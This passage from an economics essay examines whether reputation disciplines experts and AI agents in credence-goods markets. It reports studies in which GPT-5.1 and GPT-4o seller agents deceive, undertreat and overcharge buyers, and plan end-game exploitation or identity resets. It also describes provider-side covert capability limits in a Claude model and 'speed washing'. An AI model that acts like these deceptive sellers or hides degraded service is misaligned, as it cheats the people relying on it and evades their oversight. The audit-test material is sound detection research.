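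Buyers learn what they paid and whether the problem went away, so they discover undertreatment but not overcharging. A household that overpays by $25 for a fridge likewise doesn't discover the overcharge.

Two rules can restrain the expert. Liability requires the expert to solve the buyer's problem, which rules out undertreatment. Verifiability lets the buyer check which treatment the expert gave, though not whether it was the right one, so the expert has to charge for that treatment and cannot overcharge. In theory, either rule is enough to make the market work. Reputation should add nothing when buyers and experts are paired at random, because everyone knows which round is the last. Experts have no incentive to be honest in that round, and so none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

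### What 936 students did

In 2011 Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter had 936 students play the game for 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. They ran 16 versions of the market, one for each combination of liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. In the versions with reputation, sellers kept the same label throughout, so buyers could track their own dealings with each seller but not other buyers' dealings. In the versions with competition, buyers saw all four sellers' prices and chose a seller. Without competition, the computer paired buyers and sellers at random.

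The table gives the results without competition, in percent. In each cell, the first number is for anonymous sellers and the second for recognisable ones.

| Rule in force | Buyers who traded | Big problems undertreated | Small problems overcharged | Possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 → 63 | 53 → 56 | 88 → 62 | 18 → 27 |
| Verifiability | 50 → 60 | 60 → 38 | ruled out | 16 → 30 |
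| Liability | 82 → 76 | ruled out | 75 → 70 | 84 → 72 |

Liability had by far the largest effect, raising the share of possible gains that buyers and sellers achieved from 18 to 84 percent. Sellers still overcharged three-quarters of buyers with small problems, but overcharging only moves money from the buyer to the seller, while undertreatment reduces the total gains. Verifiability hardly helped, contrary to the theory. It works only if the seller earns the same on both treatments, and sellers seldom posted such prices. When they charged 6 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, they earned 4 and 2 points respectively, so they had a reason to undertreat.

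Reputation had a clear effect only when neither rule applied, in which case it increased trade and reduced overcharging. The other changes with reputation in the table, including the fall in undertreatment under verifiability, could be due to chance.

Even where reputation increased trade, buyers did not benefit. Sellers' average earnings rose from 2.69 to 3.21 points a round, while buyers earned 0.75, less than half what they would have earned by refusing to trade. The researchers suggest that the chance to recognise sellers may have made buyers too trusting.

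These buyers had little power over a seller who cheated, because they met each seller about four times in 16 rounds, could only refuse to trade, and could not warn one another. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give another reason for the weak effect, that some cheating in their game stayed hidden. They contrast it with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where reputation had a large effect. Those experiments amount to the same game with only big problems, so buyers noticed every time a seller cheated. The comparison supports the idea that reputation depends on the observation share, although the two sets of experiments may also have differed in other ways.

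Real services are probably harder for buyers to judge than those in the laboratory game, where experts always diagnose correctly and the expensive treatment always works. Schniter, Tracy and Zíka (2021), in *Uncertainty and reputation effects in credence goods markets*, point out that real experts make honest mistakes and good services sometimes fail, which makes dishonesty harder to detect.

Even with no rule in force and full anonymity, 27 percent of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. When the researchers let buyers recognise sellers and choose between them, which could have helped buyers find the honest ones, sellers still undertreated 64 percent of big problems. About two-thirds of purchases went to a seller who asked the lowest price for the expensive treatment.

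### Low prices and honest treatment

Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013), in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, tested whether price competition was undermining reputation. They had 320 people play the same game with recognisable sellers and without either rule. Sellers set their own prices in some markets. In others, the researchers fixed prices at 4 and 8 points for the first nine rounds, so an honest seller earned 2 points on either treatment.

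Over those nine rounds, sellers who competed on price undertreated 58 to 63 percent of big problems, about the same as the 61 percent for anonymous competing sellers in the 2011 experiment. Being recognisable therefore did not make them more honest. With fixed prices, the rate was 24 to 31 percent.

This result fits Klein and Leffler's argument that a seller stays honest only to protect future profit. Competition reduced that profit, and it also let sellers who had cheated win buyers back by lowering their prices. Sellers asked 7.30 points on average for the expensive treatment before they first undertreated someone, and 6.04 afterwards. Cheated buyers returned to the same seller more often than they did under fixed prices. Customers of AI agents can compare subscription fees much more easily than deals, so they may likewise stay with a cheap agent that has cheated them.

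Mimra and colleagues also let buyers in half of the markets see only their own history with each seller, while buyers in the rest saw every buyer's history. With fixed prices of 4 and 8, the shared record reduced overcharging from 71 to 41 percent. Buyers can't tell whether a single bill is inflated, but they know that half of all problems are small. If a seller has billed twelve buyers in a row for the expensive treatment, the chance that all twelve needed it is about 1 in 4,000.

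The evidence for this effect is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. The difference was borderline statistically significant. When the researchers halved the seller's margin by lowering the fixed prices to 3 and 7, the overcharging rate with a shared record was 70 percent. When sellers competed on price, those with a shared record overcharged slightly more often than those without one (87 against 78 percent).

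Under fixed prices, the theory predicted that sellers would stay honest for nine rounds to protect their reputations and then cheat. They began to cheat in the ninth round, and in the last seven rounds they undertreated 87 percent of big problems.

### A mechanic who expects to see the car again

The economist Henry Schneider tested reputation in working garages. He took a used Subaru to 40 of them after loosening the battery cable and draining some of the coolant (*Should you trust your auto repair garage?*, Managerial Econ, 2012). He said that the car sometimes failed to start and asked for a thorough inspection. Mechanics at 27 garages told him about the cable, and those at 11 mentioned the coolant, although low coolant can ruin an engine. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reports that more than half of the mechanics' repairs in the study were unnecessary.

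Schneider also varied the prospect of repeat business. On some visits, he gave an address near the garage and said he was looking for a regular mechanic, and on others he said he was about to move away. Mechanics who could expect him back did not serve him significantly better.

The honesty condition may explain this, because the promise of repeat business made the customer more valuable but no more likely to notice bad service. Some mechanics may also have been careless rather than dishonest, and the promise would not make them more competent.

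However, the test could have missed a modest effect. If 20 garages heard each story, the gap in how often mechanics found the loose cable would have had to be about as large as 50 percent versus 90 percent for the study to have a good chance of detecting it. Mechanics may also not have believed Schneider's promise, since he was a stranger.

Other field evidence is more favourable to reputation. Rasch and Waibel used checks of German garages by the national automobile association and found that garages had more incentive to overcharge when they were less concerned about reputation or in financial trouble. These factors were not randomly assigned, so the garages may have differed in other ways. In computer repair, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, found that online ratings helped customers find shops that did appropriate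 work at a reasonable price. This is evidence that reputation helps customers choose good shops (screening), whereas Schneider tested whether it makes shops behave better (discipline).

### AI models as buyers and sellers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, play all eight roles in the game, with competing sellers. They gave some sellers no goal and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the total payoff of both.

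When the models played a single round with neither rule in force, sellers with no goal or a selfish one always planned to undertreat and overcharge. Buyers dealt only with sellers who were maximising the total payoff, and those sellers set prices so low that they lost money. With liability in force, all the buyers took part.

Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers traded, but sellers with no goal or a selfish goal kept cheating. The next table shows the percentage of big problems that sellers undertreated when no rule applied. The student figures come from the version of the 2011 experiment that included competition.

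| Sellers | Anonymous | Recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 64 |
| GPT-5.1, no goal given | 100 | 87 |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the total payoff | 6 | 3 |

One sentence in the prompt changed the sellers' behavior far more than reputation did. Students fell between the extremes because some were honest and others were not, while copies of one model given the same instructions behaved much alike.

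Erlei and Meub also report that each group's buyers earned more with reputation than without it when sellers had no goal ($184 against $103 over the 16 rounds), but less when sellers were selfish ($55 against $160). These differences are weak evidence because, when nearly every seller cheats, a buyer's income depends mainly on how often the problem happens to be small. The design sets the share of small problems at half, but the reported prices and earnings imply that it varied from about half to three-quarters between these markets.

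The AI buyers mostly looked at price. They rarely considered which treatment a seller's prices made more profitable, and they kept going back to sellers who had cheated them. If households let AI agents that ignore reputation in this way choose other services for them, sellers would have little reason to protect their reputations with those buyers.

### Warrants in a simulated shop

A second simulation, TruthMarketTwin, tested a form of liability alongside ratings. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sold one another goods of high or low quality at fixed prices. A seller made $4 on an honestly advertised high-quality item and $6 on a low-quality item advertised as high. These were experience goods, since buyers discovered the true quality after each purchase. They then rated the seller with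 a thumbs up or down, so ratings could reflect quality much more easily than they would with delegated deals.

Even so, about 13 percent of sales were deceptive when buyers had only ratings to rely on. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans, all of them intended to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings would no longer hurt. Many also planned to come back under a new identity.

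The researchers then let sellers attach a warrant, a sum of money that the seller forfeits if a buyer shows that the advertised quality was false. A seller who attached one to a false claim of high quality risked $8, and a challenge cost the buyer $1. Deceptive sales fell to 3 percent. Sellers' profits rose by about a third and buyers' gains nearly doubled, partly because buyers bought more. The researchers ran each version only five times, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. When they told sellers that they were in a price war, sellers made about as many deceptive sales with warrants as without them.

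A seller who lies under a warrant earns $6 if nobody challenges the claim and loses $2 if someone does, so lying earns more than honesty unless buyers challenge at least a quarter of false claims. Buyers can easily do that when they can see the quality. In the household example, the provider gains $5 by shading a deal and has a 3 percent chance of losing $99 in future business. A warrant would have to put another $68 at stake on every deal to make honesty as profitable as shading, and someone would still have to prove what the comparison deal was.

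### Simulated sellers and real companies

Both simulations are a poor guide to how companies respond to reputation. A model in the game has no employees who might talk to a reporter and no business that continues after the last round. It pursues profit because of a sentence the researchers wrote and can change, while a company pursues profit because of its owners, its costs and its managers' pay. A company can also set one policy for millions of customers and measure what that policy earns, but the simulated seller makes each decision from a short history in its prompt.

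Repeating a simulation doesn't remove these differences. Fifteen markets filled with GPT-5.1 show how consistently that model behaves, but they are not equivalent to a sample of fifteen companies, and they don't show how another model would behave. The simulations are better evidence about AI systems that trade without close supervision, because the model's habits and instructions do shape how those systems act. With such systems, a provider may achieve more by instructing its agent to care about the customer than customers can by watching the agent's record.

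### When reputation can replace liability

Reputation came closest to matching liability in the markets with fixed prices. Buyers there could recognise sellers, choose between them and see when a treatment had failed, and honest sellers earned enough to have something to lose. Sellers still undertreated about a quarter of big problems, and more as the end of the experiment approached. Liability eliminated undertreatment only because the laboratory software made it impossible. In a real dispute, the buyer has to prove that the service failed, and the seller can blame the buyer. Liability also raised prices, although buyers in the 2011 experiment earned about twice as much with it as without.

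For inflated bills, the evidence favours reputation over liability. Liability for results left overcharging at 75 percent, because an overcharged buyer still gets the problem solved. The lowest rate among recognisable human sellers was 41 percent, in markets with a shared record and a good margin. These figures come from different experiments, only one of which let sellers set their prices, so the record alone may not explain the gap.

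An agent that overpays for a working fridge is like a seller who inflates a bill, so a shared record could help the household more than a promise of refunds. But buyers in the game knew that half of all problems were small, and households would likewise need to know roughly how often an honest agent pays that much.

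## When the product changes under an unchanged name

In the laboratory markets, a seller's label stood for the same student throughout, but an AI agent can change overnight while its name, logo and price stay the same. A silent update is a change to the model, its settings or its instructions that alters the agent's behaviour without notice to users. After one, a customer who looks up the agent's record may be reading about a version that is no longer in use.

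### What a record is about

Suppose a household records that its agent overpaid by $30 for a dishwasher. That record could count against the running copy of the program that bought the dishwasher, the model version behind it, the product, or the company. The copy probably stopped running when the job was done. The model version is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, produced by training, and other companies may use it too. The product combines a model with instructions, tools, memory and the software that connects them. The company owns the name and collects the subscription fees.

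Which of these matters depends on what the household wants from the record. To predict the next price, it needs information about the current product, which changes more often than anything else on the list. If it wants to punish a bad price, the penalty has to fall on the company, because losing a customer hurts the company and not the program.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that agents built on language models cannot support a reputation. They describe reputation as a loop in which people record someone's conduct under a name, the record affects how much business that person gets, and the fear of losing business improves the conduct. The loop works for humans because a person lasts, remembers, dislikes being shunned and cannot easily become someone else.

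Hu and colleagues argue that an agent lacks all of these traits. Its operator can replace the model, instructions, tools or memory at any time. Its apparent character comes from training and instructions, and a few lines of text can alter it. Its weights stay fixed while it works, so punishment doesn't change them. Its operator can also delete it and start an identical one within seconds. They compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who may have a different personality at each meeting under the same name.

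One reply is that the company lasts even if the agent doesn't, so its owners and managers will feel the loss if the household cancels its subscription. Hu and colleagues partly agree. They write that companies can have reputations because shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. Holding the operator responsible works for today's services, where customers can identify the operator. Hu and colleagues expect it to work less well as agents pass jobs on to other agents and the person nominally in charge understands little of what happens. It would fail for agents that pay for their own computing and answer to nobody.

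A household that subscribes to a well-known provider knows whom to blame, so it can still threaten to leave. The argument is harder to answer on prediction, because the household's evidence from spring may describe a different agent from the one it uses in autumn, even if the company is the same. Updates therefore weaken screening more than discipline. How much they weaken it depends on how far a typical update changes the agent's bargaining, which we cannot infer from the nature of agents.

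### New names and old ones

Hu and colleagues also draw on a 2001 result by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick about markets where a new name is free. A cheat with a ruined name can return as a newcomer, so everyone has to treat newcomers with suspicion. Newcomers, including honest ones, have to "pay dues" by accepting worse terms until they have earned some trust. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does better.

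In the earlier example, a provider gained $5 by shading a deal and risked $99 in future business from the household. If it could drop its name and win a similar household the next day on the same terms, being caught would cost it nothing. If a newcomer had to give up $60 in profit before customers trusted it, being caught would cost the provider $60. The chance of detection would then have to be about 8 percent per deal to keep it honest. A famous company would lose more by dropping its name, but a small operator on an open marketplace for agents might not.

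Public registries are meant to prevent this by giving each agent a lasting identity. The proposed standard ERC-8004 ties an agent's identity to an Ethereum wallet address, where its ratings build up. But Hu and colleagues point out that the operator can replace everything behind the address and keep the ratings. Other researchers have proposed lasting identifiers for agents that work like aircraft tail numbers. Hu and colleagues reject that comparison because changes to an aircraft leave physical traces and require a new certificate, while an agent can change without any outward sign.

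An operator could exploit this by using a careful agent for thousands of small purchases, which might take only hours, and then switching to a worse agent at the same address for large ones. Hu and colleagues call the rapid build-up of a good record "speed washing." A permanent identity does not prevent the switch, though it does stop an operator from escaping a bad record.

### A silent update as an unseen change of seller

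In 1999 Steven Tadelis modelled business names as assets that sellers can buy from one another. He found that sellers trade names actively if customers cannot see the change of owner, and that good names never end up only with good sellers. The reason is roughly that if they did, customers would trust a good name so firmly that bad results would hardly hurt it, and bad sellers would want to buy it too.

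A silent update resembles such a sale. Suppose that each update leaves the quality of the agent's bargaining as it was four times out of five, and otherwise replaces it with a new draw that is equally likely to be good or poor. A household should then revise its estimate of the chance that the agent is good after every update, even if it has seen no new deals:

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × 0.5

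A household that was 90 percent sure of its agent should be 82 percent sure after one update. With an update every two months, it should be only about 60 percent sure after a year. The one-in-five chance is invented, and a company with careful testing might do much better. But any chance of this kind moves the household's estimate back towards the one it would have for an unknown agent.

With an update every two months, the household makes about three purchases per version and sees a comparison for only one purchase in ten. Most versions are therefore replaced before the household sees any comparison, and it needs about 56 to judge a version reliably. If each version's quality were unrelated to that of the one before, the household could tell a good version from a poor one about 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

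Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem. If four updates in five leave quality unchanged, a comparison from the previous version is worth about 0.8 of a new one, a comparison from the version before that about 0.64, and so on. The household's history, however long, is then worth less than two new comparisons. It could be worth 56 only if more than 99 updates in 100 left quality unchanged.

Pooling helps much more, because a thousand households together could judge a version before the next one replaced it, but they need to know when the version changed. Suppose an agent bargains well for ten months and then, after an update, starts to overpay by $25 per purchase. Its average overpayment for the year is about $4, which looks like a slight weakness rather than a new and serious fault.

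Updates also make bad records outdated. A household that dropped a poor agent two years ago may be avoiding one that now bargains well, and the hot stove effect described earlier would keep the household from finding out.

### Why replacement can make sellers try harder

As noted earlier, reputation can discipline a seller less once customers are nearly certain of its quality. George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in 2001 how the possibility of unseen replacement can prevent this. In their model, inept firms can only do poor work, while competent firms can work hard or coast. Customers see results, which are an imperfect sign of effort. Now and then a firm leaves, and a new owner, who may be inept, takes over its name without customers knowing.

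Customers can never be sure that a competent firm is still in charge, so bad results keep alarming them, and the competent firm has to keep working to set itself apart. In the household example, if the household is 99 percent sure that its agent is good, an unfavourable comparison lowers that figure by only about a quarter of a percentage point. With the updates assumed above, the household should never be more than 90 percent sure after an update, and at 90 percent the same comparison lowers its estimate by 2.3 points, about nine times as much.

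More frequent updates strengthen the incentive to do good work only up to a point. If customers expect the agent to be completely different next month, good work this month proves little, so there is little reason to do it. The finding also assumes that customers see outcomes fairly often, and a household that makes only two comparisons a year may never see the bad outcome that would warn it.

Mailath and Samuelson also found that inept firms can profit from buying an excellent name and depleting it, whereas competent firms prefer an average name that they can improve. An AI provider could be tempted to do something similar without a sale, by building trust with an expensive model and then switching to a cheap one. In the economic models, a firm is replaced by chance or through a sale, but an AI provider decides when to update its agent and what to replace it with.

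### Faults in Claude, August 2025

Anthropic has documented several changes that users did not know about at the time. In August 2025 its strongest model, Claude Opus 4.1, gave worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours. In a notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), Anthropic attributed the problem to a change to the inference stack, the software that runs the model on the company's computers. Anthropic reversed the change and then found the same problem in the older Opus 4. In the same notice, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), the company wrote that it often makes changes intended to improve efficiency.

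Other faults lasted longer. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describes a bug that affected a small percentage of requests to another model, Claude Sonnet 4, from August 5 to September 4. A separate bug affected Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. The company thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests had gone to the wrong servers, and the company admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems internally.

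Willison notes that Anthropic has said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Anthropic kept to that rule, but users still received worse answers, because a version number identifies only the weights, not the systems that run them.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes.

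| Change | In force | Days | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | 34 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Agent's earlier reasoning deleted after an hour's pause, by mistake at every later step instead of once | March 26 to April 10 | 15 | Agent became forgetful, repeated itself and used up users' limits faster |
| New instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to April 20 | 4 | Scores fell 3 percent on one of the company's tests |

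The weights of the models stayed the same, and developers who used the models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected. The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague and uneven decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Its own staff and tests did not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from its engineers, who took over a week to find the cause.

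Anthropic credited users with making the fixes possible, especially those who sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted reproducible examples. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic had initially implied nothing was wrong, and that some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions. The company reset every subscriber's usage limits as compensation.

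By the earlier calculation, a provider with a million households could detect a difference of $1.60 per purchase in a day, but this assumes that it compares the old and new versions on the right measure. Anthropic tested the instruction about short messages for weeks without seeing any harm, and found the 3 percent drop only when it ran a broader set of tests.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5, June 2026

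When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it limited how well the model would help with building advanced AI systems, for example designing AI chips. The company wrote in the model's system card, a safety document, that users would not be able to see these limits (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would alter the request or adjust the model to make its help less effective. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

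Researchers objected to the covert limits within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that one critic called them "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic apologised the day after the release. The company kept the limits but made them visible. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that flagged requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that users see a notice each time. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records the change in a list of corrections dated June 11.

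The quick reversal shows that customers and critics can discipline a company even when they cannot discipline a program. But they could react only because Anthropic had disclosed the policy. Users would probably have taken much longer to discover it from the answers alone, because few requests ran into the hidden limits and the weakened answers looked much like ordinary ones.

### Accident, economy and policy

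A customer who notices worse results can rarely tell from them whether the provider made a mistake, saved money or intended the change. The difference matters because a mistake is evidence about the provider's competence, whereas hidden savings and hidden policies are evidence about its loyalty.

Anthropic says the faults of August 2025 and the deletion of Claude Code's reasoning were accidents. This is easier to believe about the deletion, because it prevented the company's systems from reusing text they had already processed. That used up customers' limits faster and probably made their requests more expensive to serve, which a company trying to save money would not want.

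The motives for the lower reasoning effort and the shorter messages are less clear. Anthropic wanted to shorten long waits that made the program appear to freeze, and to make the newest model less wordy. Both changes also reduced the computing used per task. Nolan reports widespread speculation that the company was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic said that demand had strained its infrastructure, but denied that it purposely degrades its models. The company could have had both motives, since a company short of computing power has a reason to favor any change that uses less of it.

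The company limited Fable 5 as a matter of policy, explaining that it feared the model would speed up AI development by others with weaker safeguards. A provider can have a good reason to serve someone other than the user, but the user still needs to know about it to judge the answer.

These episodes came to light mostly because programmers can check whether the code they get runs, and many of them use the same tool for similar work all day. Nolan reports that one security firm's chief executive told reporters his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code.

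A household could not have shown that a shopping agent had become worse in a similar way. Suppose a cut in reasoning effort led the agent to overpay by $10 per purchase for 34 days. The household would make about two purchases in that time, with less than a one-in-five chance of seeing a comparison for even one of them. A thousand households that pooled their records would collect about 190 comparisons but would need about 350 to detect a $10 difference, so the agent would return to normal before anyone could show that something was wrong.

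### Testing whether the model has changed

Researchers have developed tests that detect, from answers alone, whether one model has replaced another. They designed most of these tests for a related problem, in which a reseller charges for a well-known model but secretly runs a cheaper one.

In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced model equality testing. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and measures how similar the answers are, character by character. The test statistic is the average similarity within the service's answers, plus the average within the copy's answers, minus twice the average between the two groups. It should be close to zero if both groups come from the same model. The tester shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates the statistic each time to find out how large it can get by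 chance.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the service. For each of 100 prompts, they also generate 100 answers with a trusted copy. They score every answer by how unexpected its words are to the copy, and work out where the service's answer ranks among the copy's, as a fraction from 0 to 1. If the models are the same, the 100 fractions should be spread evenly. The test measures the departure from an even spread with

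ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

where n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest fraction. With 100 prompts, the smallest should be near 0.005, the next near 0.015, and so on. The researchers report a difference if a value of ω² that large would occur less than 5 percent of the time with identical models.

They tested the method on services that answered some requests with a version of the model whose weights had been rounded to save computing. On average across all possible shares of such requests, from none to all, the test detected heavy rounding (to 4 bits) 39 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the model. It detected lighter rounding (to 8 bits) in two of the three models only about 5 percent of the time, no more often than it would flag an unchanged model.

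False alarms are a bigger problem in practice, because honest companies run the same model with different settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for this. Their test also scores how surprising each answer is to a trusted copy of the model:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the surprise

Companies vary settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The test looks for the temperature at which the batch's scores balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of honest differences in settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than about five to eight out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request. The researchers set this limit by running the real model under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

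On 26 honest services, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. When a cheaper model secretly answered 10 percent of requests, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. When Mei and colleagues adjusted the two older tests to allow for the same honest configurations, neither detected this level of substitution.

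The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect. In one case the test caught it at most 7 percent of the time, even when the previous release answered a quarter of the requests. This matters for silent updates, which usually replace a model with a closely related one.

All these tests need a trusted copy of the model, and nobody outside the company has one for a closed model such as Claude or GPT. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a copy by asking simple questions many times, such as which number the model would pick from a list. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so the frequencies work like a fingerprint. The paper compares a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service, using five questions and 250 requests, for less than five cents.

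A tester could use the same idea to detect an update by comparing a service's saved answers from March with its answers in April. Weekly tests with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms a year, compared with six real changes in the household example.

### A changed model and a worse deal

These tests detect a difference in the text, but the household wants to know about the price. An update could change an agent's favourite numbers and phrases without affecting how well it bargains. It could also make the agent bargain better. None of the statistics shows whether deals have become better or worse.

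Tests can also miss important changes. Claude Code's deletion bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a tester who sent short, separate questions would never have triggered it. If a provider changed the order in which its software lists shops to favour those that pay commission, the model's answers to general questions would stay the same.

A test that detects a change may not identify its cause. Miao and colleagues point out that a flag can result from a different model, an added tool or new instructions. One service openly adds its own instructions, and *API-TAIL* flagged it in 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. Not knowing the cause matters less to a household than to someone who suspects a reseller of fraud, since new instructions can worsen the household's deals just as a new model can.

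Such a test is mainly useful for finding out when an agent changed. Users who share their comparisons could then start a new average from that date, and auditors would know when to measure the agent's deals again.

### Version notices and fixed versions

Users don't have to detect the changes that a provider announces, but a provider can't announce a bug that it doesn't know about. A useful notice would give the date, the part that changed, and the effects the provider expects users to notice. Even then, people often don't act on notices. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning effort in a message inside Claude Code and later added reminders that users could raise it, but most users kept the lower setting.

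The visible fallback in Fable 5 gives better notice for some purposes, because it appears when the change affects a particular request and so shows the user which answer to doubt. A shopping agent could similarly report that it had used a smaller model or contacted fewer sellers than usual for a particular purchase, though the principal would still have to trust the report.

Another remedy is to let customers keep a fixed version for a year or two. Evidence about that version would then stay relevant, and even a small group of households could pool enough of it to judge the version. A fixed version also limits moral hazard, because the provider cannot lower the agent's quality after customers have signed up. Customers still have to find out whether the version was good to begin with.

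Freezing the weights is not enough, however. In August 2025 the weights stayed the same but the answers got worse, and in spring 2026 the changes were in the software and instructions around the model. A frozen version of a shopping agent would also have to keep the same instructions, tools and way of ranking sellers. An old version may also bargain badly against sellers' newer agents, and it would still need security fixes, which would change it.

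Hu and colleagues favour a stricter remedy that they call configuration binding. Cryptographic methods would tie an agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory, and any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. They acknowledge that how small a change should count is still an unsolved problem. If correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions erased the record, the household would rarely have one to consult.

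A full reset would also reward the wrong providers. A provider with an excellent record would have a reason to postpone useful updates, while one with a poor record could clear it by changing a sentence. Every provider could in effect take a new name at will, the problem Friedman and Resnick warned about, and customers would have to distrust each new version until it had built a good record.

A partial reset, like the 0.8 in the example, avoids both extremes. Users would have to estimate the right fraction from how the company's earlier updates turned out, which is part of the company's record rather than any one version's. Anthropic's history is unusually easy to study because the company published the dates and causes of its faults. A provider that had the same faults and didn't disclose them would appear to make safer updates.

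## One brand over many products

A household that has never tried a company's negotiating agent may have used the company's chatbot, search tool or coding assistant for years, and will probably judge the agent by them. Companies benefit from this through umbrella branding, the practice of selling several products under one name so that each affects what buyers think of the others. Canon, for example, was known for its cameras when it put its name on photocopiers in the mid-1970s. A familiar name is especially attractive for delegated deals because customers can judge a chatbot's answers far more easily than a negotiated price.

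Rasmusen sorts the economic models of umbrella branding into two groups, which match the earlier distinction between screening and discipline. In signalling models, the products already have a certain quality, and the company's choice of name may reveal it. In incentive models, the company can still cheat, and a shared name gives it more to lose if it does.

### The choice of name as a signal

Wernerfelt (1988), in *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, treated an established name as a bond that a company forfeits if its promise proves false. If a company puts the name on a poor new product and customers find out, they may conclude that the old product is poor too. The name is therefore a credible sign of quality if the company has enough to lose. Miklós-Thal (2008), in *Linking Reputations*, points out that this result assumes that good products never fail and that using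 the old name costs more than inventing a new one.

Cabral, in *Stretching firm and brand reputation*, drops the extra cost and assumes that all of a company's products have the same quality, which only the company knows. Customers see how well each product performs. A company with higher quality expects its new product to perform better and so to improve opinions of the old one. So for any given reputation, a company puts its existing name on the new product only if its quality is above some threshold. If the new product matters little to profits, the threshold is higher for companies with better reputations, because they have more to protect.

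In Cabral's model, a famous name on a minor new product is an encouraging sign only if customers can see how the product performs, because a company's true quality affects its gain from sharing the name only through that performance. If customers never learn what terms a negotiating agent could have got, a company with a disloyal agent gains as much from sharing its name as a company with a loyal one. There is then no quality threshold for sharing the name, and the name doesn't help customers tell the two companies apart.

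Miklós-Thal models a company whose products can differ in quality. She finds that a shared name can show that two products are alike, but it can never prove that both are good. A company with one good product and one poor one may use separate names to protect the good one. A company with two poor products may use a shared name for the short-term gain, since customers will soon find out about each product anyway.

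Even this weaker signal works only under several conditions. Both products must matter to profits, the company must care about future sales, good and poor products must perform differently, and customers must still be unsure about both products. Customers know the chatbot well after years of use, and good and poor negotiating agents look much alike to them, so in Miklós-Thal's model they would learn nothing from a shared name.

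### How much a good chatbot reveals

Customers may still reason that a company that makes one good product probably makes other good ones. The strength of this inference depends on the correlation, r, across providers between the quality of the product customers can see and the loyalty of the negotiating agent. If both follow bell curves, knowing the product's quality exactly reduces the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the agent's loyalty by a fraction r². At r = 0.3, the variance falls by 9 percent and the standard deviation by less than 5 percent.

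In the household example, half of the agents cost $25 more per purchase than the other half, which gives a standard deviation of $12.50. Suppose that shading accounts for the whole difference. If a provider's coding tool is one standard deviation better than average, which puts it ahead of about five in six rivals, the household should expect that provider's agent to save 0.3 × $12.50 = $3.75 per purchase compared with an average agent, or $75 a year.

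The household can also compare this evidence with what it learns from its own deals. Extending the formula that Cabral uses for learning from noisy results, n price comparisons remove this share of the uncertainty:

V / (V + N/n)

Here V is the variance between agents, 12.5² or about 156, and N is the variance of prices for other reasons, 75² or 5,625. Setting the share equal to r² gives the number of comparisons that are worth as much as perfect knowledge of the visible product:

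n = 36 × r² / (1 − r²)

| Correlation r | Uncertainty removed | Equivalent comparisons | Years to collect them at two a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
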